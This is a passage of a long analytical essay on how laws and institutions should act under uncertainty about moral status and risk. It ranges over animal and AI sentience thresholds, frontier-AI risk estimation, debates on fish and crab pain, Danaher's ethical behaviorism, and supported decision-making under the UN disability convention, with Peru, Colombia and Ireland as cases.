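Whether a risk falls below the bar can depend on whether acts are assessed separately or together. In one of Sebo and Long's examples, a being has a one in forty chance of mattering morally, and an action has a one in forty chance of harming it if it does. The combined chance is one in 1,600, which is low enough to ignore under their bar. But suppose a company does the same thing to a hundred copies of one AI system, which either all matter or all don't. If they matter, and the risks to each copy are independent, the chance of harming at least one is about 92 percent. The overall chance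 is then about 2.3 percent, well above the bar. The company could therefore treat the risk of each act as negligible even though the risk of its whole policy is substantial.

Large numbers cause a worse problem for weighting. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, start from an estimate of about 10¹⁹ living insects. If insects are 10 percent likely to have a millionth of a human's sentience, their combined weight is

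10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10¹²,

against roughly 8 × 10⁹ for humanity. A panel with seats in proportion to these weights would have about a hundred representatives of insects for every human one. The one in a thousand bar doesn't prevent this, because 10 percent is far above it.

Sebo resists the most drastic conclusions on practical grounds. For example, people often know better how to help other humans, and they have to look after themselves to look after anyone else. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that such reasons will always be enough. They leave open whether we should accept that humans come second or reject the principles that lead to that conclusion. A government that weighs interests this way would need some limit on how far it follows the totals, and it can't derive that limit from the probabilities alone.

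### Standards, and rules with more steps

In law, this view usually takes the form of an open standard, such as a duty to take reasonable care. A court applying it can consider all the evidence in a case without asking whether any single measurement crossed a line. The drawback, as Kaplow pointed out, is that courts have to repeat this work in each case.

Suppose a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 to apply, while a standard costs 100 to write and 10 to apply. The standard is cheaper for fewer than 100 cases, and the rule is cheaper for more. If there are twenty kinds of case and lawmakers must spend 1,000 studying each, the rule becomes cheaper only after about 2,200 cases. Standards therefore work best when cases are rare and varied. A regulator that examines a few very different AI models a year might reasonably prefer a standard, but a police force that makes thousands of similar traffic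 stops would waste a great deal of effort applying one.

Rejecting a single cut-off doesn't mean giving up on deciding in advance, though. Kaplow separates how finely a law distinguishes between cases from when its requirements are set. Tax codes are written beforehand, yet they make far more distinctions than a jury would if a judge simply asked it what a taxpayer should pay. Similarly, the government in the example could publish its thresholds of 1, 3 and 33 percent before anyone studied limpets.

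More steps make a law harder to write, learn and apply. Kaplow thinks they are most worthwhile when cases differ greatly in the harm they do and are easy to tell apart. Animals and AI models may well differ greatly, but it is very hard to tell a 2 percent chance of sentience from a 4 percent one.

### Whose probability?

Caviola and Saad asked 67 people with expertise in areas such as digital minds, AI policy, forecasting and philosophy about the prospect of computers with subjective experience. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports median estimates of a 90 percent chance that such computers are possible in principle, and a 20 percent chance that they would exist by 2030, 50 percent by 2050 and 65 percent by 2100.

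A median hides disagreement, since half the panel can be far below it. In an earlier survey of people at a conference on consciousness, in 2018 and 2019, about two-thirds believed that present or future machines could be conscious, and the rest did not endorse even the possibility. Anyone certain that machines can't be conscious should answer zero for every date. Such people are also less likely to become experts on digital minds, so the choice of panel affects the estimate. An institution that scales its concern to the probability would give the interests of AI systems in 2030 a fifth of full weight if it trusted the median, and none if it trusted the firmest skeptics.

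Estimates of catastrophic misuse have similar problems. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that there are few past incidents to learn from, so assessors have to rely mostly on models and expert judgment. Companies know what their systems can do, while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them, so neither has all the information needed for a good estimate.

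This uncertainty also lets a company steer the estimate toward the answer it wants. Suppose its staff divide a biological attack into five steps and think a user of its model would have a 60 percent chance of completing each step, given success at the earlier ones. The chance of completing all five is then 0.6⁵, or about 7.8 percent. Lowering each figure to 50 percent reduces the overall chance to about 3.1 percent. Nobody outside the company could show that 60 was right and 50 was wrong, but the change would move the model from above a 5 percent threshold to below it.

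Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to give each step to a different assessor. Using different assessors would make it harder for one person to adjust the total, though the company might still choose them. Fixing the acceptable risk in advance stops a company from deciding afterward that a high risk is acceptable, but gives it more reason to produce a low estimate.

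Even with a reliable probability, an institution would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the frequency regulators would accept for accidents that kill 1,000 people ranged from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference. The strictest limit was a Swiss one for tunnels and fixed installations, and the loosest was set by a British body for transporting dangerous substances.

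### Combining lines and weights

British safety law has long used both methods together. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which is an open standard. The national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also divides risks into bands. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explained to inspectors how to apply the bands at major chemical sites (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"). Above an upper limit, the operator must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Below a lower limit, following up-to-date good practice is normally enough. Between the two, the operator must adopt any reasonable safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

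The cost that counts as grossly disproportionate depends on the risk. Near the lower limit, the operator might have to spend only as much as the measure is worth, but near the upper limit it might have to spend ten times as much. In 2008, the guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million. A measure expected to prevent a tenth of a death was worth about £165,000, and the operator of a plant near the upper limit might have had to spend up to £1.65 million on it. HSE admitted that ten was only a suggestion and that it was unclear how the multiple should rise between the limits.

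Koessler and colleagues propose a different combination for AI. A company or regulator would first decide how much added risk of, say, a biological attack is acceptable. Analysts would then trace the ways a model could contribute to an attack and estimate how capable it would have to be to push the risk past that limit. That estimate becomes the capability threshold against which the company tests its models. The company would thus use uncertain probabilities mainly to set the threshold, and more dependable test results to decide whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic has since moved away from fixed thresholds and toward risk reports.

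Some decisions leave little room for a graded response. A hospital either operates on a confused patient against her wishes or it doesn't, and a company can't partly retract a model's weights once it has published them. In such cases, a person who weighs probabilities still has to choose a probability at which to act, and that is also a line.

A company can't follow both a fixed test and a fresh estimate when the two disagree. Suppose a model reaches a capability threshold, and the company's analysts then conclude that the model adds almost no risk because few terrorists would be able to use it. The company must install safeguards if it follows the threshold but can skip them if it follows the estimate. Koessler and colleagues would treat risk estimates as one consideration among several for as long as they remain unreliable. The company would still have to decide how much weight to give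 them, and it should do so before the results arrive. If it would profit from a low estimate, the public has good reason to insist that it follow the threshold.

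## The demand for proof first, and the view that behavior is enough

Whether a government uses a threshold or weighs probabilities, it acts on evidence that leaves the underlying fact in doubt. Some people think this misuses tests, and that experiments on crabs should change the law only if they can show whether crabs feel pain. Skeptics about animal pain think the behavior seen so far doesn't settle the question, and they want stronger evidence before anyone acts. Ethical behaviorists think the right behavior is enough to settle it, or at least to settle as much of it as morality requires.

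### What a body can do without feeling

In *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), the neuroscientist Brian Key points out that only humans can report pain. Researchers have to infer it in other animals from behavior, and Key doubts that the tests are reliable. In *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness*, he gives the example of a reflex in the human leg. When something harmful touches the sole of the foot, the hip and knee bend and pull the leg away, even in patients with complete spinal cord injuries, who have no feeling in the leg. So jerking away from a hook does not by itself show that a fish feels anything.

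More complicated behavior can also happen without awareness. *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) presents a debate between three imaginary characters, and the skeptic relies on *blindsight*. People with this rare condition have damage to the visual part of the brain and report seeing nothing in a certain area, but their eyes still guide their actions there. One patient who said he was completely blind walked down a long corridor and steered around barriers researchers had placed there. If a person can do this without conscious vision, an animal's skillful use of its senses doesn't show that it experiences anything.

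Mason and Lavery (2022), in *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, looked for such behavior in plants and protozoa, in spines disconnected from brains, in mammals and birds without a working cerebrum, and in humans who were unaware. They found that these subjects can approach and withdraw from things, seem to show emotion, and react differently when they have gone without food or received painkillers. They call these measures "red herrings" and want researchers to stop inferring sentience from them.

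The finding about painkillers complicates the case for pain in fish. Trout injected with acetic acid rock from side to side and rub their lips, and later studies tested whether morphine reduces this, as Elwood (2021) recounts in *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*. If a painkiller can change the reactions of something that feels nothing, a reduction after morphine is weaker evidence of pain than it seems. Elwood thinks the combined experiments on fish and decapods still show more than reflexes, because the responses last a long time and involve central processing. He concludes that pain is a distinct possibility in both groups, though nobody has proved it in either.

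The likelihood ratio shows how much of the skeptics' argument an institution should accept. Suppose 95 percent of animals that feel pain pull away from an injury, and so do 90 percent of those that feel none. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so seeing an animal pull away raises a 10 percent probability that it feels pain only to 10.5 percent. A legislature should leave such a reaction off its list of indicators. But the weakness of one indicator is a reason to choose better ones, and it doesn't support waiting for proof.

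### The argument from anatomy

Key would rather judge by brain anatomy, because he starts from the engineering principle that structure determines function. Across vertebrates, smell depends on particular structures in the front of the brain, and locomotion on circuits in the spinal cord. If pain also depends on particular structures, an animal without them can't feel it, however it behaves. Fish have no equivalent of the six-layered neocortex of mammals, and *Fish Welfare in Recirculating Aquaculture Systems (RAS)*, a review from February 2026, describes this absence as central to arguments that fish don't feel pain.

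Elwood (2016), in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion*, answered with a comparison to sight. Many vertebrates and invertebrates see well with eyes and nervous systems completely different from ours. If sight required a human visual system, these animals would be blind. The European Food Safety Authority's animal welfare panel has also concluded that some fish have "brain structures potentially capable of experiencing pain and fear".

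The comparison has a weakness, because researchers can check whether an animal sees by changing what is in front of it, but they have no such check for pain. Key's method has the same problem. Scientists know which brain structures matter for human pain because people tell them when they hurt. Their reports can help show what pain requires in humans, but they can't rule out that another kind of brain could produce it.

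### Costs, and a bar that nobody can fail

Skeptics also object that no animal can fail a low bar, since researchers can always run another experiment. For example, in one experiment described by Woodruff (2017), shore crabs spent less time under a shelter where they had received electric shocks. When the experimenters changed the design slightly, they did not find that the crabs learned to avoid the shelter. Birch's BAR, which requires only one credible indicator, doesn't specify how many failures should cancel a success.

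The problem grows with the number of attempts. Suppose researchers run 20 independent experiments on animals that feel nothing, each with a 5 percent chance of a spurious positive result. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

With a significance level of 0.005, it would be about 10 percent. Birch replied to his commentators that his proposals would protect decapods but not microbes, so the bar does exclude some organisms. But this doesn't show that a group of animals would ever fail after years of determined testing. For that to happen, a legislature would have to count the negative experiments as well.

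Skeptics also worry about the burden of precaution. Birch grants that protecting every animal, including the nematodes and fruit flies that many laboratories depend on, would seriously obstruct biomedical research. The burden on people who farm or catch fish is less clear. Ben Diggles, a specialist in aquatic animal health, considered what would have to change if fish do feel pain. He found it hard to see how the best fish farms would do anything differently, because they already have to avoid stress to keep their fish healthy and the product good. He thought guidelines for anglers could already minimize stress, but that commercial fisheries might have to change some practices.

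If he is right about farms, a law requiring current best practice would cost the best farms almost nothing, which weakens the case against precaution for farming. Commercial fishing is harder to decide, because a false positive could take away people's livelihoods and a false negative would affect a vast number of fish.

### No certainty about other humans either

Birch's main reply to the demand for proof is that nobody can meet it even for humans. The moderate character in his dialogue asks what justifies his belief that other people are conscious, since they might feel nothing and merely talk as though they had experiences. He rejects this possibility because he has no evidence for such an enormous hidden difference between himself and everyone else. The simpler explanation is that other people have experiences much like his. He then applies the same reasoning to a dog that bounds after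 a ball, and thinks it would be a double standard to accept the inference for people but refuse it for dogs.

The skeptic answers that science has stricter standards than everyday life. Someone who sees a shoe print in the snow may infer that someone walked there, but a scientist should appeal only to causes that researchers have independently shown to exist and to be able to produce the effect. Darwin met this standard for natural selection by first showing what animal breeders could do. Nobody has met it for conscious experience, and on some theories experience has no effect on behavior. The moderate replies that each of us has evidence from our own case. He went back to a museum this year because he enjoyed it last year, and he can't believe that the enjoyment had nothing to do with it. The skeptic replies that such private evidence has no place in science.

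Someone who sides with the moderate can still think that the evidence for a crab is much weaker than the evidence for a person. Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, points out that when a person reports pain, we have more than their words to go on. We also know that the person has a nervous system like ours and a body that can suffer the injury, learned as a child what pain is, and shares our evolutionary history. A fish shares some of this, and a crab rather less. Birch's reply shows that certainty is the wrong standard, but it leaves open how close any particular animal comes to the human case.

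A government that waits for near-certainty is also following a decision rule, with a very high threshold. Under the formula that weighs the two errors, a threshold of 99 percent is right only if protecting an animal needlessly is 99 times as bad as failing to protect one that suffers. A skeptic could defend that ratio for a very expensive measure, but hardly for a rule about stunning lobsters. Birch's skeptical character doesn't defend it. He keeps to strict standards because he thinks they are good for science, and he doesn't see it as his place to second-guess the wider political context. A biologist could take the same view and decline to write that crabs feel pain, but still vote for a law to protect them.

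### Turing's replacement

The opposite answer to the problem of other minds is to judge by behavior alone. Alan Turing opened his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and put it aside almost at once, because he expected endless arguments about what "machine" and "think" mean. He replaced it with the *imitation game*. If a machine converses so well that a human interrogator can't tell it from a person, we should treat it as thinking.

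Turing expected objections. A year earlier, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had done so. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. We can't check the inner lives of other people either, so he saw no reason to demand such a check for machines.

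Konigsberg describes Turing's proposal in two ways that don't quite fit together. In the first, Turing sets aside the question of whether machines really think as unanswerable and irrelevant in practice, so his game is close to a decision rule, a policy for how to treat machines that converse well. In the second, passing the game fully answers that question, so the game is a criterion for what thinking is, or at least for when we may say that it is present.

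### Danaher's ethical behaviorism

The philosopher John Danaher applied similar reasoning to morality in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* (2019). He began with Sophia, a robot with a humanlike face to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship in 2017. Critics compared this to putting a dress on a smartphone. They assumed that no performance could give a machine *moral status*, which a being has if there are moral limits on how others may treat it. Danaher argued that performance can be enough:

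1. If a robot is roughly equivalent in its behavior to a being that people widely agree has significant moral status, it is right to give the robot the same status.
2. Robots can be roughly equivalent to such beings in their behavior.
3. So it can be right to give robots significant moral status.

"Roughly equivalent" means that the robot consistently shows most of the relevant behavior in similar circumstances. It doesn't have to copy incidental behavior such as fidgeting or scratching its nose.

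Most of the dispute is about the first premise. Danaher argues that whatever moral status depends on, be it consciousness, interests or personhood, we can only infer it from what we observe, so consistent behavior must be sufficient grounds for believing in it. He calls this *ethical behaviorism*. It is a claim about evidence; he doesn't claim that pain is nothing more than pain behavior, and he accepts that sentience may be what ultimately makes cruelty wrong. He counts brain activity as behavior too, since instruments can record it. In any case, neuroscientists learn which patterns go with pleasure by asking people in scanners how they feel.

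Danaher tests the view on *philosophical zombies*, imaginary beings that look and act exactly like humans but experience nothing. He thinks we should treat a zombie like anyone else, because we can't have a duty to sort beings by a feature we can't detect. When a reviewer asked about a confirmed zombie, Danaher replied that a zombie could never be confirmed, because no evidence would be strong enough to outweigh its behavior.

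On this view, if a dog's yelps and flinches are our reason for thinking we have duties to it, then we owe the same duties to a robot that yelps and flinches in the same way. Anyone who disagrees has to find a different reason for protecting the dog, and Danaher expects that reason to be some other pattern of behavior, which a robot could also show.

### Materials, makers and pretense

Danaher rejects the objection that robots are made of the wrong material to have moral status. He asks us to imagine learning that a loving spouse of twenty years is a silicon-based alien, and he thinks it would be cruel to withdraw the spouse's moral status for that reason. Being owned doesn't count against a robot either, since people once owned other people, and the ownership had to change.

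Danaher answers the objection that robots would only be pretending with the example of a friend who limps into your office complaining of a sore leg. If you see him sprinting the next day and learn that he complained to nobody else, you can conclude that he was faking, but not if he limps everywhere. Danaher would test robots the same way, by looking at more of their behavior to expose pretense or rule it out.

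Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2026) restate a different objection, that moral standing doesn't derive from a being's properties, whether sentience or any other. In earlier work they emphasized relationships, such as whether people have given an animal a name or brought it into their home. Danaher allows that such relationships might be further grounds for moral status, but he doubts that a robot that behaved just like a human would lose its claim because nobody had named it.

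Danaher's reply to the philosopher Michael Hauskeller is less convincing. Hauskeller argued that as long as we can explain a robot's behavior by its programming, we have no good reason to think it expresses anything. Danaher answered that a genetically engineered child would still have full moral status, so being designed can't disqualify anyone. That is true, but Hauskeller's objection was about evidence. If an engineer programs a toy to yelp when struck, it will yelp whether or not it feels anything, so the yelp has a likelihood ratio of 1. The engineered child's cries can't be explained this way.

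*Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020), a critical study, makes the related point that the theory is strongest as an inference to the best explanation. But if the theory is read that way, it is hard to see why behavior should always be decisive. Engineers may know exactly why a robot yelps, and that knowledge affects which explanation is best. The problem is greater for language models because they learn from human writing about feelings.

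### The competence standard

The neuroscientist Grigori Guitchounts makes a more modest proposal in *When The Machines Deserve Our Consideration*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*. Philosophers distinguish the "easy" problems of consciousness, such as how a brain stores memories or directs attention, from the "hard" problem of why any of this feels like something. Under Guitchounts's *competence standard*, we should treat an AI system as potentially conscious when it is robustly competent across the full range of easy problems, from telling objects apart and learning from experience to having lasting goals and self-awareness.

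Unlike Danaher, Guitchounts says outright that his standard is "not a consciousness detector". He thinks nobody will ever know whether an AI system has experiences, and that it is safer to show consideration to a mimic than to deny it to a conscious being. He compares this to his work with laboratory rats. He never proved that they could feel, but their apparent fear and their preference for comfort were enough for him to treat them with some care.

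This is close to a decision rule, but it doesn't specify what a company owes to a partly competent system. Guitchounts asks for competence across the full range, yet he also thinks there is no sharp cutoff and that consideration should grow in proportion to competence. He argues that we should extend consideration because we can't know that a competent system isn't conscious, but we can't know that about a thermostat either. The standard makes sense only if competence raises the probability of experience or the amount of suffering at stake. Guitchounts suggests that it raises the amount of suffering when he argues that a being able to remember and anticipate pain probably suffers more.

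Konigsberg, by contrast, wants researchers to keep behavioral tests but also study how systems produce their answers. He argues that since Turing, AI researchers have treated correct answers as evidence of reasoning without examining the process behind them. A machine could in principle answer every question from a huge table of stored replies, and a purely behavioral test could not distinguish it from one that works the answers out. Konigsberg compares the field to psychology between about 1913 and the late 1950s, when behaviorists refused to study inner processes and so could not explain much of what people do.

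How much this matters depends on the underlying fact. Working instructions for a weapon are equally dangerous whether a model memorized them or reasoned its way to them, so a company applying a capability threshold doesn't have to decide whether its model truly understands biology. The company still has reason to care how the model produces its answers, because a model that has memorized them is more likely to fail on problems the evaluators didn't set. The gap between behavior and the underlying fact is wider for pain, since even perfect predictions of a robot's behavior would leave open whether it feels anything.

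### Where the difference changes a verdict

Ethical behaviorism is a view about which evidence justifies believing that a being has moral status, while a decision rule settles only what to do. The distinction makes little practical difference when protecting the being burdens people very little. If a robot dog yelps, cowers and learns to avoid a person who kicks it, just as a real dog would, Danaher would conclude that we have a duty not to kick it. An official who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it feels pain could also ban kicking, because the ban would burden people very little, but someone who insisted on proof would leave the robot unprotected.

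The verdicts differ when helping one being means abandoning another. Suppose a firefighter can carry either a dog or a robot dog out of a burning house, and nobody has a backup of the robot's memory. If the two behave alike in every way that matters, Danaher's principle gives them roughly equal claims. But if the firefighter is certain that the dog feels and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the robot feels just as much, leaving the dog would do ten times as much expected harm, so the firefighter should save the dog. Danaher could object that the 10 percent figure must rest on what the robot is made of or who built it, and he thinks such facts can't defeat the evidence of its behavior. Anyone who accepts Hauskeller's point about programming will think that such facts can defeat that evidence.

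Costs also affect the two views differently. If protecting crabs became much more expensive, an institution using the cost formula might stop protecting them, even though their behavior hadn't changed. An ethical behaviorist would have no reason to change their belief about the crabs, because the price of a stunning machine doesn't affect how strong the behavioral evidence of pain is.

Danaher does consider the consequences of mistakes when he asks how demanding the comparison should be. A high standard would require a robot to behave like a competent adult human, while a low one might require it only to match a chicken or a mouse, which some robots may already do. He leans toward a low standard because he thinks excluding a being that deserves concern is worse than including one that doesn't. That is a reason to treat the robot as though it had moral status, but it doesn't make the robot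 more likely to have it. Here his argument depends on weighing the two errors against each other, as a decision rule does.

The two views also differ in how widely a conclusion applies. A legislature can limit its acceptance that crabs feel pain to a law on slaughter, but someone who believes that a robot has moral status can't limit that belief to one purpose. Danaher distinguishes moral status from legal rights, but he thinks we may have to question the laws that let people own robots if the robots behave like beings that already have moral status.

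## The case for fixing legal standing without a test

Proponents of a tradition strongest in disability rights law hold that some legal standing should not depend on evidence about what a being can do or feel. They differ from skeptics, ethical behaviorists and people who set thresholds or weigh probabilities, who all let a being's treatment depend on such evidence. They also hold that the state should help adults make their own decisions instead of testing whether they can.

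### Article 12 and the functional test

The main legal text is Article 12 of the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2006. It requires states to recognize disabled people's *legal capacity* on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and to exercise them through legally recognized acts, such as signing a lease or refusing an operation. Some laws grant only the standing to hold rights, for example by letting a man with a learning disability own a house but treating his signature as invalid when he tries to sell it.

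Article 12 doesn't mention mental capacity. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, the expert body that monitors the Convention, interpreted the article to mean that people have legal capacity simply because they are human, and that a lack of decision-making skill, real or perceived, never justifies taking it away. States had been removing legal capacity because of a person's diagnosis, a decision that looked unwise, or a failed functional test of how the person understands and weighs information. The Committee rejected all three practices.

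It objected to the functional test for two reasons. First, officials discriminate against disabled people when they apply it. A bank doesn't check whether an ordinary customer can weigh the terms of a mortgage, but it may want an assessment if the customer has Down's syndrome. Second, those who use the test presume to assess the inner workings of the human mind accurately, and then take a core right from anyone who fails.

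Skeptics about animal pain have similar doubts about behavioral evidence, but they conclude that the law should leave crabs unprotected for now, while the Committee concludes that the law should leave people alone. In both cases, doubt about the test favors the outcome that applies when there is no test result.

On their own, the two objections support using a better test and applying it to everyone. The Committee goes further, because a right that people have by being human would not depend on any test, even a perfect one.

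In *Achieving CRPD Compliance*, a report from the University of Essex's Autonomy Project, Martin, Michalowski and colleagues (2014) defended the functional test in English law. They agreed that disabled people are far more likely than others to face an assessment and to lose legal capacity afterward. But they argued that an unequal effect is not always discrimination. The exam for firefighters, for example, excludes many people with limited mobility, and nobody thinks the Convention forbids it. They proposed asking whether a practice has a legitimate aim, relies on an objective difference, and is a reasonable means to that aim.

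To show that the functional test is reasonable, Martin and colleagues compared two patients who refuse a drug with unpleasant side effects. One understands that the drug could well cure her potentially fatal illness, and the other can't understand this even with help. Accepting the first patient's refusal respects her autonomy, but accepting the second's may only let the patient die. The Committee had also denied that mental capacity is an objective phenomenon, because it depends on social and political contexts. Martin and colleagues replied that unemployment depends on these contexts too, yet there is an objective difference between high and low unemployment.

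Martin and colleagues agreed with the critics about another part of English law. A person who can't make a decision lacks mental capacity only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Suppose two people are equally unable to weigh the risks of where they live, and only one has such an impairment. The law lets someone else decide only for the person with the impairment. They wanted Parliament to delete this condition.

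The remaining dispute is about what "on an equal basis" means. The Committee allows states to restrict legal capacity for reasons such as bankruptcy or a criminal conviction, provided the same rule covers everyone. Martin and colleagues think the functional test meets that condition, because a paramedic can also use it to override a confused accident victim who has no disability. The Committee thinks a rule about decision-making skills can't be neutral, because some disabilities consist partly of weaker decision-making skills.

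### Supported decision-making

The Committee wants states to replace *substitute decision-making*, in which someone else decides for a person, with *supported decision-making*, in which others help her make and carry out her own decision. A supporter might explain a contract in simpler words, interpret the gestures of someone who doesn't speak, or go with her to the bank. She can refuse the support or end it at any time, and she has the right to take risks and make mistakes. Outsiders can challenge a supporter who ignores her wishes. The state must also guard against undue influence, which the Committee recognizes by signs such as fear, threats or deception.

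When nobody can establish what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the Committee requires the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of a judgment about their best interests. Suppose a woman with advanced dementia can no longer say where she wants to live. Her doctors might think a nursing home would be best because she would be safer there. Someone interpreting her will and preferences would start from the forty years in which she refused to leave her village.

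Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’*, shows that the quoted phrase is ambiguous. It may mean the most accurate account of what the person wants, or the best way of finding out. Skowron prefers the second reading, because asking people what they want can change what they want. Offering someone a new option may change her preferences harmlessly, while undermining her confidence changes them abusively. Someone who checks only whether the final account of her preferences is accurate can't tell these cases apart.

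The choice also affects how a court could check an interpreter's work. If accuracy is the standard, the woman's will becomes another underlying fact that nobody can observe. A court can more easily establish whether her son visited her, spoke to her friends and showed her the alternatives.

### Coma and psychosis

Psychiatrists and governments have objected that the General Comment could harm people in crisis. Freeman and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights*, argued that it threatens disabled people's rights to health, liberty, justice and life. According to MDAC, a mental disability rights group, Denmark told the Committee that people would risk exploitation and neglect if nobody made care and treatment decisions for them. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* notes that other UN bodies, including the Human Rights Committee, have disagreed with the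 call to abolish substitute decision-making.

Martin and colleagues' starkest example is a person in a long coma, who plainly can't decide how to spend her money. The chance that an assessor is wrong about this is close to zero, so the risk of error, which is the usual argument for caution about removing rights, carries little weight here. The Committee would reply that someone may act for her if they follow the best interpretation of her wishes. Someone else therefore signs the papers under either system, but the systems differ in what should guide that person.

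Even when legal standing is fixed, a test remains. Somebody has to decide whether it is still practicable to determine what a person wants, and they can only judge that from her behavior. The threshold is much lower than in the functional test, because she only has to be able to express some preference. Someone with a severe learning disability who can't follow an explanation of compound interest may still make it very clear whom she wants to live with.

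Acute psychosis is harder because the person usually does express a preference. A diabetic man may become convinced that his insulin is poison and refuse it. The General Comment requires respect for his decisions even in a crisis and rules out forced treatment, even though he may die from a choice he would have rejected a week earlier. Martin and colleagues would let doctors treat him if he can't understand what the insulin does, and they accept that doctors will sometimes override a person who did understand.

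The man could also write an advance directive. The Committee would let him choose when it takes effect, as long as the trigger isn't an assessment that he lacks mental capacity. He might choose three nights without sleep, or the moment his sister and his doctor both think he is ill. This would be a decision rule with a behavioral threshold, but he would have written it himself. It is less clear what should happen if he reaches the threshold and then objects, since the Committee also says that he can refuse support at any time. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* argues that the earlier instructions should be able to override his current preferences.

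The Essex group later proposed a compromise, which Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Essex Autonomy Project Three Jurisdictions CRPD report just published* summarizes. Anyone acting for a person whose ability to decide is impaired would have to presume that her wishes should prevail. They could depart from those wishes only if this was a necessary and proportionate way to protect her rights, freedoms and interests as a whole. This keeps the functional test but reduces the harm to a person who wrongly fails it, because she will still usually get what she asked for.

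### Peru, Colombia and Ireland

In 2014 Martin and colleagues knew of no country that had abolished substitute decision-making altogether. Peru and Colombia have since come much closer. Peru's Legislative Decree 1384 of 2018 recognized the full legal capacity of disabled adults and ended guardianship on grounds of disability. Colombia's Law 1996 of 2019 did much the same and barred courts from opening new guardianship cases. Adults in both countries can formally appoint supporters.

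Both laws make exceptions for people who can't communicate. A Peruvian judge can appoint a supporter for a disabled person who cannot express her will, or for someone in a coma who had not already chosen one. In Colombia, other people can ask a court to arrange support if the person cannot express her wishes by any means and her rights are at risk. The supporter may then have to act for her, based on the best interpretation of what she would want. Both countries have replaced a test of whether a person can reason with a test of whether she can express her wishes, which far fewer people should fail.

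Ireland kept the functional test but changed its consequences. Its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015, in force since April 2023, is phasing out *wardship*, under which a court took over a person's affairs. The law now offers three levels of help: an assistant who gives information and advice, a co-decision-maker who decides jointly with the person, and a court-appointed representative who decides on her behalf. The representative must follow her will and preferences rather than her best interests, as The Irish Times' *Fears over management of €1.7bn fund linked to slow exit from wardship* (2026) explains.

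Ireland had 2,173 wards in April 2023, and 1,602 adults were still in wardship at the end of November 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Funds and unfamiliarity are key wardship worries*. The courts had discharged only 250. The Act gave the courts until 26 April 2026 to review every ward, and Irish Legal News' *Adult wardship system to continue past phase-out deadline* describes a bill that would let them extend the deadline.

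The National Disability Authority's *Leaving the wardship system* reports that judges appointed representatives for 78 percent of the 250 people, or about 195. They found that another 13 percent could make their own decisions and discharged them without any support arrangement. The same body's *Research on the transition from wardship* adds that the other 9 percent received co-decision-makers. Its researchers watched more than 60 discharge hearings and found that judges gave great weight to what each person wanted.

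The 13 percent are people whose affairs a court had been controlling but who, a judge found on review, could manage them themselves. This figure isn't a clean estimate of the old system's false positives, because some of these people may have recovered since they became wards. The 78 percent can't be generalized to all disabled people, since everyone in the group had already been a ward. Evidence about life afterward is limited, as only five of the 27 wards in the study had completed the process. Participants described feeling empowered, but also anxious about decisions that many of them had not made for years.

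Few people outside wardship have used the lighter forms of help. The Government of Ireland's *Minister of State Higgins welcomes Independent Report on the Effectiveness* counts more than 7,000 registered arrangements. Over 5,000 are enduring powers of attorney, which people make in advance, and over 2,000 are orders appointing representatives. An earlier count in Hayes Solicitors' *Assisted Decision Making (Capacity) Act 2015* found only 202 agreements with assistants and 185 with co-decision-makers. The firm attributes these low numbers partly to limited public awareness. The Committee had warned that adding supported decision-making while keeping substitute decision-making would not satisfy Article 12. The Irish figures fit that warning, but they would look the same if most former wards did need a representative.

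### Sorting by age and by species

Many ordinary laws also sort people by category instead of testing individuals. Most countries grant the full power to make contracts at 18, even though some seventeen-year-olds are prudent and some nineteen-year-olds are reckless. States accept these errors because examining every teenager would be expensive and would give the examiners a great deal of power. Being wrongly excluded is also easier to bear for a seventeen-year-old, who only has to wait a year, than it would be for a disabled adult. The Committee accepts different treatment for children, whose best interests remain a primary consideration under the Convention.

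But age is a stand-in for maturity, and legislators could raise the age if they learned that people mature later. The Committee thinks ability is the wrong basis for the right, so it doesn't use being human as a stand-in for the ability to decide. It would not regard leaving a person with a decision she can't make as an error. Its critics can accept this and still point to the harm she may suffer.

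Animal law also uses broad categories in place of proof that an animal feels pain. Britain's Animal Welfare Act 2006, as passed, covers all vertebrates except humans, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a particular kind of frog feels pain. If Key is right about fish, the Act protects a vast number of animals that feel no pain, and if crabs do feel pain, it wrongly leaves them out. Ministers can add invertebrates when scientific evidence supports it, which limits how long such wrongful exclusions last.

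The philosopher Kristin Andrews proposes a wider category and wants scientists to presume that all animals are conscious. Faunalytics' *What If We Assumed That All Animals Are Conscious?* summarizes her case against checking animals one by one for *markers*, or indicators of consciousness. Like the skeptics about animal pain, she thinks every animal would eventually pass, because researchers keep discovering new markers and tend to downgrade old ones instead of discarding them, and no marker counts against consciousness. Andrews would rather use the markers to study what each animal's experience is like. In a post on the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, she argues that this would produce the evidence needed for a secure theory of consciousness, and that some species might then turn out not to be conscious.

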